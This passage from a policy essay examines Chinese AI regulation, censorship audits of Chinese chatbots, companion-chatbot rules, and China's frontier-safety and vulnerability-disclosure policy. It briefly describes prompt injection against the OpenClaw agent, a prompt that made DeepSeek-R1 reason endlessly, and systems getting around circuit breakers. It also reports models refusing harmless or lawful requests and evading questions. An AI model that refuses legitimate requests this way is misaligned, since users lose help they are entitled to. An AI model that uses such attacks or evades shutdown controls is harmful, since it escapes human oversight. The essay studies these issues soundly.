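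If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only the minimum number on the three plainly political risks, those risks account for 150 questions, or 7.5%. A model that got all of these wrong and the rest right would be expected to score 92.5%, above the pass mark of 90%. But it would fail the refusal test if it answered the forbidden questions on the same risks. There are at least 60 of these among the 500 forbidden questions, so the model would refuse at most 88%, short of the required 95%.

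Privacy lacks this second safeguard. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 40 on the two privacy risks, and the refusal set need not include any. A model that disclosed personal information in all 40 answers could therefore pass both tests. The refusal test must cover discrimination, so the stricter treatment is not purely political. But the test need not cover any risk in the group that includes users' health and privacy.

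These calculations use the standard's minimums. Companies choose most of their own keywords and many of their own questions, and CAC officials can run whatever tests they like, so politics probably counts for more in practice than the minimums suggest. None of the 31 risks concerns a system that escapes human control. (China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers that danger, but it is not binding.)

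### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in versions from 2023 and 2025. They took the topics from events that censors had suppressed, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and in most cases asked each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rate was 60% for BaiChuan, about 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. No American model had a refusal rate above 2.8%.

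The models also differed in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models in that test. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Filters can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

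Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what makes Chinese models refuse political requests, since a high refusal rate could mean that they avoid politics in general. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising people and others only for help expressing an opinion, and some supported the government while others opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, with only the names changed. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

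| Type of request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Asks for help organising people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

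The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government but only 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone. King, Pan and Roberts had found the same pattern among social media censors a decade earlier. This is what one would expect if the restrictions mainly target coordination. Requests to organise something non-political raised refusals by only eight percentage points, so the word "organise" does not explain the result.

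Still, the models refused 42% of requests that involved only criticism, which is a lot for a system that supposedly tolerates it. When asked in Chinese to classify the requests, three of the models correctly labelled 95% of the critical ones as not involving mobilisation, yet they refused many of them.

Language changes the form of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised refusals by 29 percentage points, about as much as the 27 points in English. But the models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2% of their English ones. Counting refusals therefore misses more censorship in Chinese than in English.

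Chinese models also differ from one another. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with harmless requests and with requests for claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the critical ones. For ten of the 19 models, the gap was less than ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied more often with the critical requests than with the harmless ones.

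### Regulation, training data or nervous companies?

These audits cannot prove that Chinese law caused the censorship they found. Chinese and American companies train on different data and serve different customers, and a Chinese company may also be more cautious than the law requires. Liu and colleagues held everything about a request constant except the country, but they could not randomize which government regulates a developer.

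Pan and Xu have some evidence that regulation explains the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one whose version predated the 2023 measures. But ChatGLM came out of a university, which might explain its openness just as well.

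Training data also affects models' answers, including those of American models. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to a study that Osmonbekov (2026) described in *Fortune*. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found Chinese propaganda in only one of 1,200 English answers from DeepSeek-R1 and two of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In Chinese, propaganda appeared in both models' answers, about 1.5 times as often in DeepSeek's.

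Propaganda therefore seems to depend heavily on the language of the question, which is what we would expect if models learn it from Chinese text. For refusals, Pan and Xu found a much smaller difference between languages than between Chinese and American models, although every model refused more often in Chinese than in English. A model that had only learned from censored text would probably give biased or ignorant answers, while a refusal usually means that somebody trained the model to refuse or added a filter.

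Tests provide direct evidence of such filters. Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench* before its Kimi K3 model could answer. When Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own service in early 2025, some prompts produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers compared with mostly Western models, but a copy on Amazon's servers did not. The restrictions a user meets may therefore depend on who runs the model, although Amazon could also have altered its copy.

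Models can refuse political questions for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about politicians from elsewhere, but some of the answers it counted as refusals were admissions that the model had no knowledge of the person. The table from Liu and colleagues shows that American models have sensitivities too. When they compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the Chinese models' extra caution on political requests could not be distinguished from chance.

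Company caution may best explain the refusals of plain criticism. A company may lose its right to operate if it lets a forbidden answer through, whereas refusing too much mostly annoys its users. Weibo faced similar pressure but sometimes disobeyed for fear of losing users. Chatbot companies may be more obedient because they need to file before they can launch, and because their own products generate the offending words. The standard does penalise excessive refusal, but only on a set of questions the companies write themselves.

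Comparing a company's model before and after filing, or its domestic and overseas versions, would help separate these causes. Premise 3 does not depend on the answer, though, because it concerns what the state backs. The standard's 95% refusal requirement is better evidence of that than any chatbot's behaviour.

### Children, privacy and companion chatbots

Calling this whole system "content control" leaves out many of the protections it gives users. The 2026 rules on human-like AI services are the clearest example. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins goes through the rules article by article in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

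Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other services of this kind, and parents can see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and may not obstruct anyone who tries to leave. They may not use sensitive information from private chats for training unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it.

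These protections address real dangers and suggest that the government cares about more than censorship. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, notes that emotional dependence and manipulation raise problems well beyond traditional content moderation. The penalties are further evidence of this wider concern. Under the companion rules, a serious violation brings a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), which rises to as much as 200,000 yuan if it endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

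The objection refutes the description "content control", but it is weaker against the theory. Protecting a lonely teenager from a manipulative chatbot is a general public good, like a clinic, so premise 1 implies that an autocrat will supply it. A ruler could also gain popularity by restraining companies that parents dislike.

Even these rules include political control. Article 8 begins its list of forbidden output with threats to national security, subversion and separatism, and includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. An AI companion must therefore avoid politically unacceptable views of the past as well as emotional manipulation.

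Some protections also give the state more power over users. To protect children, companies have to identify which users are children, and identity checks make anonymous use harder for adults. Privacy rules limit what companies can do with a conversation, but the generative AI measures also require them to keep records of users engaged in illegal activity and report them to the authorities. Chinese law treats some political speech as a crime, so users have less privacy from the police than from companies.

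The rules give parents controls and a complaint form, but no right to see a company's failed tests or to join other parents in suing it. Such rights would be harder for the theory to explain, because they would let users act together against a company or the state.

### Who bears the cost

Companies do most of the compliance work. They write and update the questions, hire the reviewers, filter the data and monitor users. The government contributes standards, inspectors and some support for testing. According to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), the companion rules also call for "sandbox" platforms where companies can test their services. There are no good public figures for what a filing costs a company or what the CAC spends on AI.

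The required manual checks are not very expensive. For a text chatbot, the main ones cover 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At two minutes each, they would take one reviewer about 187 hours, or less than five weeks. The larger costs probably come from constant updates, lost training data, launch delays and answers that are less useful to customers. A company the size of Alibaba can absorb these more easily than a start-up.

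The government has tried to limit the economic damage. Its 2023 measures exempt research that does not reach the public and put "equal emphasis on development and security". The final version dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan (Library of Congress 2023). Providers now mainly face suspension of the service and penalties under other laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for failing to deal with prohibited content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. This is 50 times the maximum fine for harming someone's health under the companion rules.

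Enforcement has followed the same priorities, at least in the cases the government publicises. Pan and Xu describe a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. The CAC publicly reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that the security company 360 and others had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of the increase in enforcement in 2026 to labelling duties and new sector-specific rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

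Enforcement may be patchy. CSET's translators question how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A regulator that demanded perfect compliance could hold back an industry the government wants to succeed.

China's rules and enforcement therefore support premise 3, but they offer little evidence about budgets. The government clearly wants safety work that gives it control over what chatbots tell the public. It has mostly made companies pay for that work, so hardly any of the cost counts as government spending in the earlier budget equation. The government pays indirectly, through whatever tax revenue it loses when the rules make its AI companies less productive. An autocrat can therefore favour this kind of safety without being especially generous in funding it.

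## Catastrophic risk in Chinese AI policy

Preventing an AI catastrophe does not help people organise against the Chinese government. It protects both Communist Party officials and their critics, which makes it a general public good. Premise 1 therefore implies that an autocrat will be willing to supply it.

A ruler who is sincerely concerned about an AI catastrophe may still not be willing to pay much to prevent one. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year of ending his rule, and safety work would halve that chance. By the reasoning in the earlier invented example, the work is worth about 0.5% of revenue to him, compared with as much as 6.25% for censorship. He would pay even less if he thought the danger was decades away or expected it to come from an American laboratory.

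### What Framework 2.0 proposes

The main Chinese policy document on these dangers in 2025 was the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The CAC guided the work, and two bodies under it released the framework that September: TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the contributors also included leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Many of the organisations that would have to carry out the framework therefore helped write it.

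The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including politically sensitive content. It acknowledges that models pick up knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that terrorists might extract it, particularly from systems that look up documents while answering. It proposes that developers leave this material out of the training data, as Tse and colleagues also recommend.

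The framework's proposals on open models are weaker. It notes that a flaw in a published model can spread to every product other companies build on it, and that criminals can retrain open models for their own purposes. But the only remedy it proposes is for somebody to assess these flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models with the government's general support, so stricter limits would have had an obvious drawback.

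To prevent loss of control, the framework calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" so that people can halt a system in "extreme situations". An engineer would still need to know what triggers the breaker, who may use the one-click control, and how to stop a capable system from getting around both. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing.

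In its list of AI's effects on society, the framework also predicts that AI will reduce the value of labour and the demand for traditional jobs. In the earlier discussion of AI income, this is the condition under which a ruler would come to need citizens less.

The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows that version 1.0 of the framework had already mentioned weapons knowledge and self-aware AI in 2024. It compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Companies can ignore the framework, however, because it is not a regulation and creates no penalties.

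A year later, TC260 replaced it with the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface describes signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, and urges vigilance in case progress becomes too fast for people to predict and control. The framework also has a new appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. But its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

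### What has become binding

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would. China had already done this with labels for AI-generated content, which TC260 planned in January 2025 and regulators began enforcing that September. As of December 2026, the framework's parts on catastrophic risk had moved more slowly.

| Measure | Status by December 2026 | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
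|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI content | In force since September 2025 | None |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Promises closer monitoring of risks but adds no new duties |
| Guide to AI emergencies | Published as guidance | Mentions frontier risks briefly |
| Standard for grading AI risks | Call for drafters in September 2025; still a priority in April 2026 | Could single out the most dangerous systems |
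| Safety standard for AI agents | Mandatory standard planned in July 2026 | Depends on the final text |
| National AI law | Government promised in July 2026 to speed it up | Scholars' proposals cover extreme risks |
| Circuit breakers; keeping weapons data out of training | Apparently still recommendations | Direct |

The grading standard would build on Framework 2.0's five risk levels, which run from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the limited reach of the Cybersecurity Law's AI article and the emergency guide.

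The agent standard looks like the closest thing to a binding rule on frontier safety. It would be compulsory, whereas the filing standard is formally a recommendation. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a state engineering centre, reports that the national standards administration issued the plan for the agent standard in July 2026.

Its origins suggest that present-day problems drove it more than fear of runaway AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026. Three security bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, warned of risks such as malicious plug-ins and hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The ministry called its advice the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March and made agents one of its six priorities for the year.

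A 90-page TC260 report on agents likewise focuses on leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. But Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out that the report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Rules written for these security problems could therefore also cover some of the danger from systems that resist control.

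China already has a working system of compulsory AI safety tests, so it could do more about catastrophic risk without a new regulator. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that officials could ask companies to include biological weapons in the safety assessments they already file. So far, the government has chosen to use the tests for other purposes. An early draft of the filing standard mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception, but the final list of 31 risks has no entry for loss of control.

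### An institute without a budget

A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

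CnAISDA only slightly resembles the British institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year (about $68 million), and tested models itself. CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order.

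Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* more bluntly describes it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. It may also lose its diplomatic role, since Geopolitechs expected a new world AI body to displace it. Another issue of the weekly digest reports that governments signed an agreement in July 2026 for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

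Singer and colleagues still think CnAISDA matters, because it gives more influence to experts who take catastrophic risk seriously. One is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris.

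### The company commitments

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the effort. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models. The commitments were voluntary, much like those that Western developers and the Chinese company Zhipu had made at a summit in Seoul that May.

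CAICT and other CnAISDA members released an expanded version of the promises in July 2025. IT Home's report on the launch (2025) lists the additions as international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most advanced systems. This suggests that the original promises barely addressed catastrophe. CAICT said it would follow up through company disclosures and testing.

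A signature is weak evidence of a company's practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade about eighteen months after the company signed. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so the grade is not evidence of a problem specific to Chinese companies. Some Chinese companies have taken burdensome precautions, such as Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

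### State-backed testing, and who pays for it

CAICT's AI safety benchmark covers more risks than its published test results do. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the benchmark. Concordia AI notes that the published results for 2025 covered only coding models and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The first results for 2026 dealt with agents on phones and other devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. Companies register to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer can presumably choose not to submit a worrying model.

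Singer and colleagues report that three other state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and CAICT, have between them run tests ranging from whether a model harms China's national image to whether it helps users make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. The Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new working group and called at its first meeting for work on frontier risks before they arrive. One of his four vice-chairs comes from a police research institute.

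Concordia AI, which is not a state body, runs what it describes as China's first monitoring platform for catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported in *AI Safety in China* that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold.

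No public total seems to exist for Chinese state spending on frontier safety. Some time after November 2023, Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, cited Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research. That judgement is now old, and the laboratories must have spent something on testing since, but the money probably came from budgets that also pay for ordinary AI development.

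State grants also fund some scholarship. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wrote about how to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. A national social science grant for research on national security law funded the work, so the grant's value is weak evidence of how much is spent on AI safety. In 2023, Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government, joined an international call to raise safety's share of AI research funding to a third.

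### Does China worry about the same risks?

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, made an early case that Chinese concern about AI safety was rising. He told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, that the Party had mostly used "AI safety" to mean ideological and political security but was starting to use it for possible catastrophes too. In July 2024 the Party's leaders had called for an AI safety supervision system, in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. Singer later called the company commitments evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers.

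Alex Colville disputed this in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He found that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the commitments had also contributed to the filing standard, whose list of risks begins with threats to the political system. Work on the standard had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed. Colville thinks they probably understood the word "safety" in the pledge in the standard's sense.

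Colville also asked three approved chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave no recommendations, only assurances that the government was protecting the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added praise for official efforts. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process".

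The overlap between the two lists of companies has limited significance, because large companies help to write many standards and any company that wants to offer a public chatbot in China has to meet this one. Alibaba could sincerely fear biological weapons and still train its model to avoid discussing Taiwan. But the overlap does show that a company's participation in safety diplomacy is a poor guide for outsiders to which risks it spends most of its time on.

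Colville wrote in July 2025, before Framework 2.0 was published, so his argument does not address its sections on weapons and loss of control. That October, Sheehan and Singer conceded much of his point, calling political content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and saying they did not expect that to change. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give non-binding documents.

| Test | Political content | Catastrophic risk |
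|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Companies test for it before launch | No general duty to test; agent standard planned |
| Who funds it? | Mostly companies | State-backed laboratories do some work; no public total |
| Is it enforced? | Publicised campaigns and penalties | No publicised penalties known |

On the evidence of December 2026, Colville is right about China's priorities, and Sheehan and Singer are right about the direction of change. The Politburo, the Party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025 and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Two more versions of the framework followed, then the working group and the planned agent standard. Colville's case will be weaker if the final standard requires developers to test for dangerous abilities and prove that people can shut an agent down, and stronger if the standard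 mainly requires logs and content filters.

### Why do the frontier work at all?

The explanation closest to the theory is that the Party fears losing political control. Sheehan and Singer point out that a system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes a Tongji University scholar who wanted China to classify existential risk from AI as a national security issue. That would place it in a field where the Party already has money and power.

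But if officials strongly feared that runaway AI could threaten the Party, loss of control should rank near the top of the government's concerns, and it does not seem to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term. Fear for the Party may explain why officials listen to warnings about runaway AI, but not why they have done so little about them.

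Diplomacy explains CnAISDA better. It has an English website, launched in Paris and has no testing staff, as one would expect of a body meant for foreigners. China also gains standing from appearing responsible while Washington hesitates. When the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue in 2026, Beijing announced it as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

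Framework 2.0 fits this explanation less well. The CAC published it with an English translation, but released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience was Chinese regulators and companies. A government interested only in its image abroad would also have little need for a domestic working group or a compulsory standard for agents.

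The scientists' efforts best explain the timing. Some Chinese researchers were worried about catastrophic AI risk by the late 2010s, well before the government showed much interest. In 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, helped found a series of meetings with foreign scientists, and Chinese experts attended the British summit where the British and American governments announced their institutes. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to this group, which wanted a Chinese equivalent and worked for more than a year to set one up. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants called on governments to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

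These scientists succeeded partly because their cause did not threaten the government. They already advised officials and held senior posts, and they asked the state to do more rather than submit to outside checks. Chinese environmental groups similarly gained room to operate by serving official goals. The need to fit those goals may also explain why the scientists have influenced documents and diplomacy more than spending, since a bigger safety budget or stricter tests would compete with the government's plans for growth.

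The remaining claim is that rulers who expect to stay in power for decades invest more in guarding against distant dangers, because they will still be in power when those dangers arrive. It reverses Ravid's argument that elected leaders neglect long-term goods because they leave office too soon. The claim is plausible in theory, but there is little sign of it in China. The think tank discounted loss of control because it seemed distant. Britain has changed prime ministers often yet gave its institute £50 million a year, while China, led by Xi Jinping since 2012, has a counterpart with no known budget.

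Comparing two countries cannot settle the matter, especially when one country's spending is unknown. The broader evidence does not support the claim either. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that public goods decline the longer a leader stays in office. Even a ruler who expects to govern for another twenty years has to stay in power through the next year, and the generals and officials who could remove him may prefer contracts now to protection against a disaster in 2040.

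## Who may examine AI in China

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing, so a Chinese parent worried about a chatbot can check whether the company has filed it. The parent has no right to see how it did in its safety tests. Premise 4, that autocrats suppress independent scrutiny of AI, depends on whether the parent, a reporter or a professor can find this out another way.

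China's main AI rules do not ban outsiders from studying AI. Most obstacles come from more general laws on online speech, software flaws, associations and secrets.

| What an outsider might do | How far Chinese law and practice allow it |
|---|---|
| Read a company's filed safety assessment | No right to see it |
| Test a chatbot | Open to anyone with an account, but forbidden prompts may cost the tester the account |
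| Publish a damaging result | No special permit for AI, but limits on political content and software flaws apply |
| Report an incident | Complaints go to the company or the authorities, who need not publish them |
| Blow the whistle | Some protection for reports to the state, little for leaks to the press |
| Sue | Possible over harm to oneself; only approved bodies can sue on behalf of consumers in general |
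| Form a watchdog group | Requires official registration, usually with a government sponsor |

### Testing, reporting and suing

Testing a chatbot for political censorship is riskier in China than testing it for bad medical advice. A red-teamer has to type what users are not supposed to type, and the filing standard requires companies to suspend people who do so repeatedly. Pan and Xu, who work at American universities, could ask the same political questions again and again. A student in Beijing who did the same would look to the company like a user it has to suspend.

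Information about incidents mostly goes to officials. ChinAI summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at a Beijing law university. According to the summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government.

Whistleblowers have a similar route. Safecall, a British company that runs whistleblowing hotlines, notes that China's constitution affirms everyone's right to report illegal acts. Measures from 2022 also require large state-owned companies under the central government to keep whistleblowers' details confidential and forbid retaliation, though enforcement varies. The measures don't cover private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but legal has even less protection, whereas California's SB 53 could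 cover such a report.

Ma, Gon and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Han Kun, report that individuals increasingly bring claims over privacy and over algorithms that charge some customers more than others. In one well-known case, a law professor named Guo Bing won compensation from a Hangzhou wildlife park that had switched its entry system to face recognition. Suing the police would be very different from suing a wildlife park.

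Ma and colleagues also mention collective actions by consumer organisations. Chinese law reserves these mainly for official consumer associations at national and provincial level, and prosecutors can bring similar cases over personal data. The parents in the earlier example could hope that an official body would sue a chatbot company for them, but they could not set up their own body to sue.

Setting up any independent group is difficult. A Chinese non-profit usually needs a government sponsor before it can register. Since 2017 foreign non-profits have had to either register with the police and find a Chinese sponsor, or get approval for temporary activities. Registering as a business avoids some of these requirements, and Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise.

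Concordia AI reports that measures issued in April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they start. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Universities in democracies have ethics boards too. Nobody yet knows whether the Chinese committees will block politically awkward work, and the public may never hear about it if they do.

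China's secrecy law could also deter a researcher who obtained a ministry's internal test results. In early 2025, the press reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, reportedly because they might reveal technical secrets. Chinese scientists have kept attending safety meetings abroad, including the one in London in April 2026. No public case seems to link the secrecy law or the law on foreign non-profits to AI safety research.

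### Who hears about a software flaw

China's clearest precedent for controlling safety findings is its 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Edwards, in *Red Vulns Rising*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, lists its main requirements:

- report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours
- publish no details before a patch is available
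- publish no code that exploits the flaw
- do not exaggerate how serious it is.

The 48-hour duty falls on the company whose product has the flaw. Independent researchers are free to look for flaws, and the regulation encourages them to report what they find to the state and encourages companies to reward them. But researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. China therefore gets more people looking for flaws while keeping control over who learns of them.

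Security researchers everywhere normally wait for a patch before publishing. Edwards points out that Western researchers, unlike Chinese researchers, are not legally required to wait and can post their findings wherever they like.

The best-known case under these rules involves Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's servers. Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Most security researchers would consider this the right thing to do, and the regulation allowed it because Apache was the product's maker. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry still suspended a threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

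The penalty was mild, and Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the 48-hour rule, because Log4j was not its product. But other companies could see that helping the rest of the world first might get them into trouble.

China probably didn't adopt this regulation out of fear of revolt. Knowing about a flaw in logging software doesn't help people organize a protest, but it is very useful to spies. The Ministry of State Security oversees one of China's two national vulnerability databases, and Edwards describes that database as built to feed the country's offensive capabilities. The precedent therefore shows how the state could take control of findings about AI, but not that it regards them as a coordination good.

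Edwards also compared the two databases with the main international list over about 15 years. They published roughly 1,400 entries before the international list did, by about three months on average. Since late 2021, shortly after the regulation took effect, the database run by CNCERT has published no entries early, while the one under the Ministry of State Security has continued to do so. Early entries were always few, so the change is only weak evidence that the regulation altered what the public learns.

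### Does the regulation reach AI?

An AI agent is software, so a flaw that lets an attacker take it over presumably counts as a vulnerability. The industry ministry's vulnerability platform has already treated OpenClaw this way, warning about certain versions of the agent in February 2026, according to Concordia AI. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University also disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and a patch for it.

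It is much less clear that the regulation covers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or deceives its users. Nothing seems to require anyone to report such faults to the ministry within 48 hours, but in January 2026 CAICT described plans that could lead towards such a requirement. It is building a specialised AI vulnerability database and standardising how security companies and white-hat hackers submit flaws. CAICT also complained that the industry had no shared platform for risk information and no common procedure for reporting and repairing risks, so some kept spreading after an incomplete fix.

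If a database like this remained voluntary and published its entries, it would help outsiders check companies. If reporting became compulsory and only officials and companies could see the entries, the Log4j arrangement would extend to AI.

Chinese researchers have published flaws in Chinese models quite freely. ChinAI reports that a group at Peking University found a harmless phrase, about the distance between two paths in a tree, that made DeepSeek-R1 reason without stopping. Random characters could have the same effect. The prompt became public, and a Chinese security site covered the discovery. A strict official might have called the prompt exploit code, since someone could have used it to waste DeepSeek's computing power.

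### Chinese tests that name Chinese companies

Some of the strongest evidence against premise 4 comes from Chinese organisations that compare Chinese models with American ones and publish the results, even when the Chinese models do worse. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* presents Concordia AI's results for 2025. On a test of 31 ways to get round a model's safeguards, only the Claude and GPT families, both American, consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

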